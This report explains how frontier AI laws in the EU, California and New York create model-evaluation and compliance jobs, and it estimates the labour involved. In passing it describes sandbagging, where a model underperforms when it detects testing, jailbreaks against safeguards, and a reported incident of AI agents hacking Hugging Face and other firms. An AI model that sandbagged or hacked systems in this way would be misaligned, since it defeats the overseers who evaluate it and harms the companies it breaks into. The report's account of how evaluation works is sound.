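# How mandatory frontier AI rules create compliance-oriented evaluation jobs

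## The rules, the work of evaluation, and how a law creates jobs

Frontier AI rules are laws that put safety duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots and coding agents. The European Union, California and New York have each passed one. All three require a company to assess whether its models could cause severe harm, document the assessment and report certain information to a public authority.

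Someone has to do that work, or at least be responsible for it. A compliance role is a job whose main output is evidence, documents or decisions showing that the company has met a legal duty, while the main output of a research role is new knowledge or new methods for measuring what models can do. It is hard to count the compliance roles that the laws have created, mostly because the leading companies were already doing much of the work before the laws required it.

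### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do and what a determined user can make it do. Developers use it to judge the model's risks. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, names three common forms in its account of the EU rules: benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks; red teaming, in which specialists attack the model to provoke harmful behaviour; and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it.

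A developer can use an uplift study to estimate whether a new model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so the developer picks a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. It recruits people with no laboratory training and randomly splits them into two groups. One group plans the task using only the internet, and the other uses the internet and the model. Biologists then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If the average grade is 40 out of 100 without the model and 42 with it, the model adds little. An average of 75 with the model would give the developer a reason to add safeguards or hold back the release.

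Even this simple test takes several kinds of labour. A biologist designs the task and the marking scheme. An engineer does the elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full capability by switching off its trained refusals, connecting it to tools and trying better prompts. Without that step, the test understates the danger. A statistician works out how many volunteers the comparison needs. Somebody then writes up the result, and somebody with authority decides whether it crosses a threshold the company set beforehand. The same grades can appear in a research paper on measuring uplift and in a filing to a regulator, which is one reason compliance work and research work are hard to separate.

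The line itself comes from a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses severe risks, what thresholds it uses and what it does when a model reaches them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had one since 2023, before any law required it. The company calls it the Responsible Scaling Policy and says that it has informed decisions about developing and deploying models. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model, which describes the model's capabilities, safety evaluations and risk assessments. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, count OpenAI among the other developers that had drawn up safety frameworks before the EU duties began, and note that leading developers promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to test models before deployment.

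The California legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. This is among the findings at the start of its statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same finding.

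Voluntary testing was patchy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that developers were inconsistent about whether and when they published model cards (shorter relatives of the system card) and what they put in them. CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism, and the existing tests appeared to lack validity. A law that requires evaluation therefore creates little new work at a company with an established testing team and a lot at one that has barely begun. One would expect the law to prompt the most hiring at the companies that had tested least, and for tasks that nobody had done before.

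### Three regimes and their thresholds

| Regime | Duties begin | Other dates | Who bears the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most advanced general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Enforcement powers from 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Enacted 29 September 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
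| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | Same two thresholds as California |

The EU's law came first. Its Article 55, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, makes model evaluation a legal duty and requires "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, sets out one accepted way to comply. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a company may instead choose its own way of showing compliance, and that older models get two extra years.

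The duties began before enforcement did, which matters for dating the effect on jobs. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, and the Commission's AI Office held technical talks with providers about their risk assessments during the year before it could fine anyone. Companies therefore needed people to prepare material and answer questions well before August 2026. Some may have hired even earlier, since the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

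California's SB 53 was the first state law of its kind. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how amendments in March 2026 brought New York's law into line with it in most respects. The law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), gives the New York law's start date as 1 January 2027, so any hiring for it up to now has been preparation. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The state laws may not last. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported on a draft federal bill that would override them. A company that takes that prospect seriously has some reason to prefer a contractor to a permanent employee.

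All three regimes decide whom to cover largely by how much computation was used to train a model, measured in elementary arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk, when its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk by its own decision, and it can change the threshold. California and New York define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and they count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Both states place the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

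Computation is a crude proxy for danger, but it is useful because a company can estimate it before training starts. California's legislature evidently cares about this predictability, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether a company can know in advance that the law will apply to it.

Very few employers meet these thresholds. Soder and Prović report that the drafters of the Code meant its safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies at a time, although about 33 models already exceeded the EU threshold in July 2025. If each company hired 20 people (an invented figure) because of the law, the total would be 100 to 300 jobs. Vacancies at outside evaluators and regulators would add to that, but the labour market directly affected is so small that one company's decision to build a team can look like a trend.

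The laws also overlap. CSET points out that training a frontier model costs so much that a company is unlikely to build a separate version for each jurisdiction, so one round of testing can serve several laws. Anthropic treats its Frontier Compliance Framework, published shortly before SB 53 took effect, as its compliance document for that law and other regulatory requirements. A second or third statute with similar terms adds less work than the first.

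### From a duty to a hire

A law leads to a hire through several steps, any of which may not happen. The law imposes a duty, which creates a task that needs labour. The company can then reassign staff, contract the work out, automate it or recruit. Only recruitment creates a new job at the company.

The duties in SB 53 can differ widely in how many jobs they create. For example, the law requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed frontier model, but they can include the required information in a system card. A company that already publishes detailed system cards may only need a lawyer to check them against a list of requirements, without hiring anyone new.

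The law also requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. When the Carnegie Endowment reviewed an earlier version of the bill, which would have required companies to publish such assessments, it wrote that no major developer was then doing this. The task is new, and because it recurs every quarter, it justifies a permanent post much better than a single report would.

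The EU Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, which a company can do by adding the duty to an existing executive's job. The Code allows automated tests for the lighter evaluations that signatories run between full assessments, so the number of tests can grow without more testers. Contracting out is harder to trace, because the developer's headcount stays the same while the evaluation firm that wins the contract can either stretch its existing staff or recruit. A count of vacancies at developers alone would miss any hiring at that firm.

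Legislators have reasoned the same way. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required outside audits starting in 2030. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, the delay would give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow to meet the demand. The committee plainly expected a legal duty to create a workforce, and expected that to take years. The legislature dropped the audit duty before passing the law, so California never tested the prediction.

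Anthropic argues that SB 53 stops developers from quietly abandoning their safety commitments once models become more capable or competition increases. If that is right, the law also protects testing and reporting jobs that already existed. For example, a team may survive budget cuts because the company now owes the state a report. Neither counts of new jobs nor job advertisements would show this effect.

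### Why attribution is hard

A law caused a hire if the company would not have made that hire without the law. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without the law, and several other pressures also encourage the same hiring.

Models have become more capable, and more capable models need more testing whatever the law requires. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says recent gains in capability renewed attention to risk at a time when the US federal government was opposing state regulation. Incidents also increase the need for testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the EU could open investigations as early as December 2026 over AI agents that had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three other firms. A company in that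 position would want more people testing and monitoring its agents even if no regulator existed. The law adds a further reason to hire, since the investigations could end in fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. It therefore makes little sense to attribute a given job to the incident or the law alone.

Commercial pressure can do the same. A bank or a hospital may ask to see test results before it buys access to a model. A developer that lists its shares on a stock exchange has to describe its risks to investors, and needs staff who can vouch for that description. Anthropic has also kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy alongside the compliance framework, as a statement of what it thinks best practice should be even where the law requires less. An evaluator there who tests whether a model can help with biological weapons may be doing so under both documents.

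The laws have exact start dates, but comparing hiring before and after them does not clearly separate these causes, because several occurred at about the same time. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) referred to risks that had recently drawn public attention, among them AI acting outside human control. A vacancy for a biological-risk evaluator that opened in September 2026 would fit the new enforcement powers, the public alarm, the arrival of stronger models and a plan the company had made two years before. An advertisement that names a statute is better evidence than the date alone, but the company may have wanted the evaluator anyway and added the legal duties to the job description afterwards.

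## The EU Code's testing duties and the evaluators they require

The EU's testing duties come from Article 55 of the AI Act, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. It requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing such as red teaming. The companies must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks the models could create in the EU, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and protect the models and the hardware they run on.

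That text does not specify how long a test should take, how thorough it has to be or who is competent to run it, so it is not enough on its own for planning a team. The Code of Practice supplies most of these details in its Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Commitments 2 to 4 cover risk assessment. Appendix 3 sets standards for the tests and the people who run them, and Appendix 2 describes models that need less testing.

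The chapter requires evaluation methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", which its glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. A company therefore needs people who follow the research and notice when a better method appears. It cannot choose a set of tests in 2025 and have junior staff rerun it for years.

### Which companies have signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, were not on the list.

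The list has shrunk since the Commission first published it in August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported some 26 companies, but the best-known developers have stayed. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic among the first to sign and reported that Meta had declined.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many employers need evaluators. The Safety and Security chapter matters only to companies with the most advanced models, and many of the 21 have probably never trained a model that large. xAI signed only this chapter, but it counts as a full signatory for evaluation jobs because the chapter contains the testing duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter can't use the Code to help show compliance on the matters in that chapter, but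 can still use it for the rest.

A company that has a covered model but refuses to sign the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". That could take more staff than signing, since the company must design its own method and argue that it is good enough. CSET expected the Code to indicate how much depth and rigour the EU would want even from these companies. The AI Office has begun to check, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI).

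### A full risk assessment, step by step

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It must do another if something seriously undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable, for example if the model gains new tools or is involved in a serious incident. It must also update the assessments of its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The signatory can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still holds.

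The assessment begins with identifying risks. Every signatory must assess four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons:** the model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
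- **Harmful manipulation:** someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Testing for these risks requires very different kinds of knowledge. A virologist can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work but is unlikely to know whether its attack on a computer network would. A company therefore needs several kinds of specialist, even if the same engineers support all of them.

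Microsoft tried to get manipulation taken off the compulsory list. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argued that manipulation is especially hard to measure in a model itself because it depends heavily on the product built around the model. The paper does not name its author at the top, but the German parliament's lobbying register, in Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economics ministry in April 2025. The drafters kept manipulation on the list, so signatories, which later included Microsoft, need people who can test for it.

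Besides the four compulsory risks, the company must look for others that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. For example, a developer about to release a model that is good at programming might write a cyber offence scenario in which a moderately skilled criminal gang uses the model to break into hospital networks and lock patient records for ransom.

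The company then analyses each risk, partly through research that does not involve the model, such as reading incident reports, interviewing experts or forecasting trends. In the hospital case, an analyst would find out how such gangs work today and how often they succeed. Evaluators would then give the model a copy of a typical hospital network and measure how far the model could get into it. The Code also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for behaviour that nobody predicted, without following a fixed list of tasks.

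Next, the company must use these findings to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code accepts a verbal rating, a matrix or a range of numbers. To continue the invented case, suppose that gangs attack 500 hospitals a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause €1 million of damage with each success. The expected damage is 500 × 0.02 × €1 million, or €10 million a year. If the company judges from the tests that the model would raise the success rate to 6%, the expected damage rises to €30 million. Making that judgement requires someone who understands both the laboratory results and how they carry over to real hospitals.

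The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, its safety framework must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached. In the hospital case, the company might set a tier at "can take over a small corporate network without human help". It must also leave a safety margin for error, including the chance that its tests understated what the model can do.

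Companies choose their own tiers, so two companies could reach different decisions on the same evidence. CSET values the rule because a company that has already defined its limit cannot quietly move it just before a release. According to assessments that CSET cited, almost no company had clearly defined how much risk it would accept when the Code came out, so defining measurable tiers was new work for many of them.

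The tiers also create a recurring need for new tests. If a model solves every task in a test, the result shows only the minimum the model can do. To show that the model is still below the next tier, someone has to build a harder test, which is closer to research than to filling in a form. This need will arise more often as models improve.

If the risk is not acceptable, the company must withhold or restrict the model, or withdraw it if it is already on the market. It must also add safeguards, such as filters on what users can ask or training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. It then has to identify, analyse and judge the risks again, so a failed assessment creates more work for evaluators.

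### The standard for tests

Appendix 3 requires the evaluations in a full assessment to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Meeting these ordinary scientific standards accounts for much of the labour. The lighter tests between full assessments need not meet the appendix's standards.

Internal validity means that a result is as accurate as possible within the test. The Code's examples of how to show it include blind grading, large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and checks that the test questions were not in the model's training data.

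Sample size alone can make a test expensive. Suppose a developer runs an uplift study in which the grades within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people it needs in each group is roughly

n = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² = 16 × (20 ÷ 10)² = 64.

Detecting a difference of 5 points would take 256 people in each group, or 512 in total. Detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many volunteers, and someone has to recruit, supervise and grade them all.

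External validity means that a test result is a good guide to what the model would do outside the test. A model that breaks into a simplified network may fail against a real one with alert defenders. A model that fails the test may still succeed in a real attack, because criminals can spend months on an attack while a test may last an afternoon. A company can support a claim of external validity by documenting how the test differs from the real world. Only someone who knows the real setting well can write that document, which is one reason to employ a former network defender or laboratory scientist.

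Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company can show this by having an independent group repeat the evaluation or by securely giving the AI Office its data and code. Researchers often write rough code for their own use, and outsiders could not run much of it without further engineering. A company might well skip that work if it only wanted an answer for itself.

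The appendix sets separate rules for elicitation. Evaluators must at least match the skill of the people who would misuse the model in the company's own risk scenario. If the hospital gang could retrain a model to stop refusing requests and connect it to hacking software, the evaluators must do the same. They must also give the model the tools it will have in normal use. The scenario the company writes at the start therefore affects how much engineering it needs later. Matching a lone amateur might take a few days, while matching a well-funded criminal group could take a specialist team.

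Evaluators also have to guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it could because it detects that it is being tested. This is difficult because a sandbagging model and a model that lacks the ability may give the same wrong answer. Evaluators may need to read long records of the model's reasoning or retrain the model to perform at its best. The Code entitles evaluation teams to the access this requires, which can include the model's internal activity and a version with few or no safeguards.

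Companies must also test their safeguards, including against jailbreaking (using prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The amount of testing depends on how much the decision to release the model relies on those safeguards. A model that could not help the hospital gang even without safeguards needs little such testing. If a filter is all that prevents the gang from getting a capable model's help, the company needs skilled people to attack the filter for as long as a determined criminal would. As models become more capable, more releases will depend on safeguards, and evaluators will probably spend more of their time attacking them.

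### Who is qualified to test

Appendix 3.4 says what kind of people should do this work. An evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The appendix gives three alternative signs that someone is qualified:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is either peer-reviewed or widely used;
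- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is very new.

These are the credentials of researchers and experienced specialists. None is in law, auditing or regulatory affairs, so a company could not meet the standard by handing its evaluations to an ordinary compliance department. The EU rules give companies a legal reason to employ evaluators, but the people who qualify are largely those a research team would also want.

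Microsoft also objected to this part of the draft. It said in its submission that requirements such as a PhD favoured one type of assessor without evidence that such people did better evaluations. It added that in large companies, researchers may devise a test that security staff or other engineers then run. Microsoft wanted the criteria to stay optional until there were proper standards for judging assessors.

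The final text goes some way towards this, whether or not Microsoft's letter influenced it. It calls the qualifications "indicative" and accepts experience in place of a degree. It also applies them to the team, which must have the right mix of skills, so a company can still employ junior engineers or people from unusual backgrounds alongside a few specialists. Microsoft's point about the division of labour is still a good one. A job advertisement for someone who only runs existing tests might not mention these credentials, even though the job exists to meet the same duty.

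The team must also have enough time, computing power, engineering support and staff. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods, including time to design or adapt a test, fix its faults, run it and analyse the results. It gives no figure for staff, requiring only that the number be adequate. A regulator could object to an obviously undersized team, but two companies could comply with teams of very different sizes.

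### Evaluators from outside the company

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test the model. This is in addition to their own testing, so they still need an internal team. The outside evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and good information security. They must not depend on the signatory financially or operationally, or be under its management. The signatory must give them the same kind of access, time and resources as its own team, but it can accept an outside firm's own assurance that the firm has enough staff.

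Microsoft argued against making outside evaluation compulsory, saying that the AI Act lets companies choose internal or external testing and that few experts were available. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, welcomed the duty in *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* as a way to bring in wider expertise and build trust in the results, and asked for more detailed guidance. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, called the provision on outside evaluators controversial. The drafters kept the duty but added two exemptions that both reduce the demand for staff.

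A company does not need outside evaluators for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference is usually one of the company's own models that has already been through a full assessment, but it can also be a model that was on the market before the Code came out. The new model must score no higher than the reference on short tests of general ability and of abilities related to the risk, and the company must have no reason to expect new ways for the harm to happen or a materially greater risk.

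Suppose a flagship model scored 80 on general ability and 60 on biology. A smaller, cheaper version that scores 71 and 52 would probably qualify for the exemption. A successor that scores 88 and 60 probably would not, because its general ability has risen, though the Code lets companies disregard minor gains that do not materially add to the risk. The exemption therefore removes most outside evaluation work on minor releases but not on major ones. It also removes the duty to give outsiders access to the model after release. If the reference model later turns out to be less safe than the company thought, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped, which could bring outside evaluators a burst of business.

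The other exemption applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It has to start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. If it finds nobody suitable, it can go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

This exemption weakens demand for evaluators when they are scarce. A shortage would normally push up fees and persuade more people to enter the field. But under the exemption, a company that finds no evaluator can release its model without paying an outside firm. The extra safety margin gives companies some incentive to keep looking, but how much depends on how strictly the AI Office assesses their reasoning.

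The AI Office is working out what should make an evaluator "qualified". The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the Office presented experts from 19 organisations with plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. A published score could make it harder for a developer to claim that it found no suitable evaluator. If the standard is high, though, few firms will meet it, and the claim will more often be true.

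Evaluation work could also come to last longer. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November 2026, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period. An evaluator can fit a 20-day test of one model between other contracts, but a year embedded with a developer is a full-time job. So far the Office is only collecting views, and the Code does not require embedding.

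Signatories also have to let outside evaluators study a model after its release. They must provide free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They cannot normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This access helps academics and nonprofits, but the Code does not require signatories to pay them. The requirement may create little paid work at signatories beyond choosing among applicants and managing their access.

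### A rough estimate of the labour

The Code does not set a headcount, but its 20-day example allows a rough estimate. Assume that a company assesses only the four compulsory risks, and that each takes three people for 20 working days. The three might be a specialist in the risk, an engineer, and someone who handles the statistics and writes up the results. One assessment then takes

4 risks × 20 days × 3 people = 240 person-days.

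At 220 working days a year, that is about 1.1 person-years. If the company does two full assessments a year, in line with the six-monthly updates, it needs about 2.2 person-years.

The number of companies is also uncertain. The drafters assumed that the Commission would apply the law to 5 to 15 providers. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter, the experts who led the drafting warned that the training threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They urged the Commission to raise it or find another way to keep the duties focused on frontier models.

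If 5 to 15 providers each completed two assessments a year, the work would take roughly 11 to 33 person-years in total. The table also shows two variations. One adds an outside team as large as the internal one, and the other has each provider complete six full assessments a year because it releases new models more often.

| Assumptions (three people per risk, 20 days each) | Person-years per provider | 5 providers | 15 providers |
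|---|---|---|---|
| Two assessments a year, internal team only | 2.2 | 11 | 33 |
| Two assessments a year, plus an equally large outside team | 4.4 | 22 | 65 |
| Six assessments a year, internal team only | 6.5 | 33 | 98 |

The team of three is a guess, and a team of six per risk would double every figure. The 20 days are also the minimum appropriate for most methods under the Code, and a company may use several methods for one risk.

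Even so, the estimate leaves out much of the work. Building a new test can take much longer than 20 days, especially when it needs a realistic computer network or a safe substitute for dangerous biology. Engineers also have to maintain the software that runs the tests. Studies with human volunteers need recruiters, supervisors and graders, and one large study could take more than the full 240 days. The estimate also omits the lighter tests between full assessments, monitoring after release, and any risks a company identifies beyond the compulsory four.

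Some of these omissions matter less than they seem to, because a company can reuse earlier work and share test software across risks. More importantly, the estimate measures labour rather than hiring, so a developer with an established testing team could supply 2.2 person-years without recruiting anyone.

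## The EU Code's reporting and governance duties and the staff they require

Under the EU rules, companies must document their models as well as test them, justify their decisions to release them, and say who in the company is responsible for the risks. The duties other than testing call for writers, risk managers, lawyers and auditors more than testers. Some of these duties also apply to many more companies than the testing duties do, because Article 53 of the AI Act covers all providers of general-purpose models, whether or not the models pose systemic risk.

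### Documentation for every general-purpose model

Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and inform downstream providers, the companies that build their own AI products on its model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* includes a Model Documentation Form that covers the technical documentation and the information for downstream providers. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from these two documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

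The form covers the model's architecture, licence, intended uses, training process, data sources and energy use. Most answers are short. The recommended lengths for ten of the written answers add up to about 1,600 words, so a technical writer could draft them in a few days once the engineers had supplied the facts. Getting the facts can take longer. For example, a company must report how many megawatt-hours it used for training, and if it rents its computers, it may have to get that number from their owner. If it cannot estimate the number, it should say what information it lacks.

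Somebody at the company also has to keep track of which information each recipient may see. The AI Office can ask for a model's total number of parameters, a measure of its size, while downstream providers and national authorities get only a range. The company must give downstream providers their part of the documentation without waiting for a request, but the AI Office must request its part and state its legal basis and purpose.

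Answering downstream providers' questions may be the larger job. If these providers need more information to understand the model's abilities and limits, or to comply with the Act themselves, the developer must normally supply it within 14 days. A developer with thousands of business customers could receive a steady stream of such questions and might add people to its support or legal team.

Under the separate copyright duties, signatories have to name a contact for rights holders and deal fairly with their complaints, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. None of this is evaluation work. A company that makes only smaller general-purpose models could comply with Article 53 without employing anyone who can test for dangerous capabilities, and many of the Code's signatories may be in that position.

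### Keeping the safety framework up to date

The other reporting and governance duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets them out in Commitments 1 and 7 to 10, beginning with the safety framework. A company must approve its framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

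The company's framework must include an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. Besides evaluators to measure its current models, the company needs someone who studies trends in computing power and training methods to forecast what future models will be able to do.

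The company must also check, at least once a year after release, whether the framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it. It has to record any lapses and the reasons for them, and plan how to prevent more. This work is close to an audit. If a framework promises a round of quick tests each time training computation doubles, a reviewer would look up when each training run passed those points and check that somebody ran the tests. The people who should have run the tests are badly placed to write that review, so the duty gives a company some reason to employ a separate reviewer.

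### What goes into a Model Report

Before releasing a covered model, a signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. It has to include:

- the reasons for proceeding, meaning why the company considers the risks acceptable, when that reasoning would stop holding and how the company made the decision;
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests and drew out the model's abilities;
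- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows;
- descriptions of the model, its safeguards and security, and how the company intends to develop it over the next six months.

The reasons for proceeding are probably the hardest part to write. In the hospital example, a developer worries that criminals could use its model to break into hospital networks. The developer might argue that the risk is acceptable because the model cannot take over a network without human help. It must then say what would undermine that argument, such as a new tool that lets the model work unattended for days. Whoever writes this must understand the tests well enough to see how they could mislead. A company could give the job to an evaluator or to a writer with a technical background,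 but not to someone who only knows the law.

Supplying the random samples is mostly engineering work. The samples let the AI Office read what the model did, which an average score can hide. Drawing them at random stops the company from picking flattering ones. A company that ran 40 relevant evaluations would have to supply at least 200 samples. The AI Office can ask for many more, so evaluators need to store complete records in a form that others can search later.

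Outside evaluators write their own reports and control their publication, so the company has less to write. But it must explain why it chose those evaluators, or why it was allowed to use none. The rest of the Model Report draws on the research, security and product teams, so someone has to collect their contributions and make sure they are consistent. At a large developer, this could easily occupy a programme manager.

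Companies have a lot of freedom in how they write these documents. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, warns that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ between companies. A shared format would make drafting more routine, so companies could give more of it to compliance staff without research experience.

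Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes the broader criticism that companies do not have to disclose judgement calls, such as what counts as a conclusive test or when to stop testing, as decisions. This is only partly true of signatories. Their Model Reports must describe how they decided to proceed, and signatories must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments in case the AI Office asks. Even so, a company could report its test results in full without explaining why it stopped testing when it did. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, and somebody at each company would then have the job of recording them.

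### When the reports are due

A company must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and can redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, but it must immediately provide an interim report with its reasons for proceeding, which are the part that needs the most expertise.

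Updates to the Model Report follow the same schedule as the risk assessments behind it. A company must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, or sooner if something seriously undermines its reasons for proceeding. As with the risk assessments, it can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. It can also skip the update if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for every risk the company has identified.

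A developer that releases its flagship model on 1 September must update its report on the model by 1 March, unless it is about to release a more capable model on, say, 20 March. If it plans to give the flagship a powerful new tool in November, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before customers can use the tool. A developer that often upgrades its models would be working on reports for much of the year, so it has good reason to employ a permanent writer.

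A company has five business days to hand over an update after approving it under its own procedures. It must write the update before that period starts, within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning that it needs one, or sooner if the six-month limit or a planned release comes first.

Signatories must also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summaries leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards if published. Deciding what to leave out takes both a lawyer and someone who knows which details would help an attacker. Smaller companies can give less detail in the full Model Report.

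### Who is responsible for the risk

Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts and suggests who should hold each:

- Oversight of the whole process goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee.
- Ownership of the risks goes to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- Support and monitoring goes to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
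- Assurance, which means checking that the process is adequate and telling the board, goes to someone like a head of internal audit.

Companies do not have to use these job titles. Under the Code, a company that follows the suggested arrangement is presumed to have met the measure, but it can divide the responsibilities differently to suit its structure. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simpler arrangement, in which a single board member can be mainly responsible for oversight.

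Oversight and ownership rarely require new hires, because every large developer already has a board and a head of research. The other two responsibilities can, because a young company may have no internal auditors, and its most senior safety executive may also run a research division. To benefit from the presumption, the company has to move that responsibility to someone else.

If 5 to 15 providers each had to recruit a chief risk officer and a head of internal audit, they would create 10 to 30 senior posts. The real number is probably lower, since companies the size of Google and Microsoft already employ people in such roles. But people in these roles also need staff. A chief risk officer, for example, needs people to read the test results in order to monitor risk.

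The separation also affects evaluators, because the suggested arrangement makes the chief risk officer responsible for "conducting risk assessments" while the head of research manages the risks. An evaluation team that answers only to the head of research fits this arrangement badly, since its findings could delay that person's own product. A company could solve the problem by moving the team, which would create a compliance-oriented evaluation department without hiring anyone.

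The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) identifies Measure 8.1 as the part of the governance duties that most needs clarifying. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist, which may encourage companies to recruit people who have done similar work elsewhere. A risk manager from a bank or a nuclear plant would recognise the four responsibilities, even if the technology were unfamiliar.

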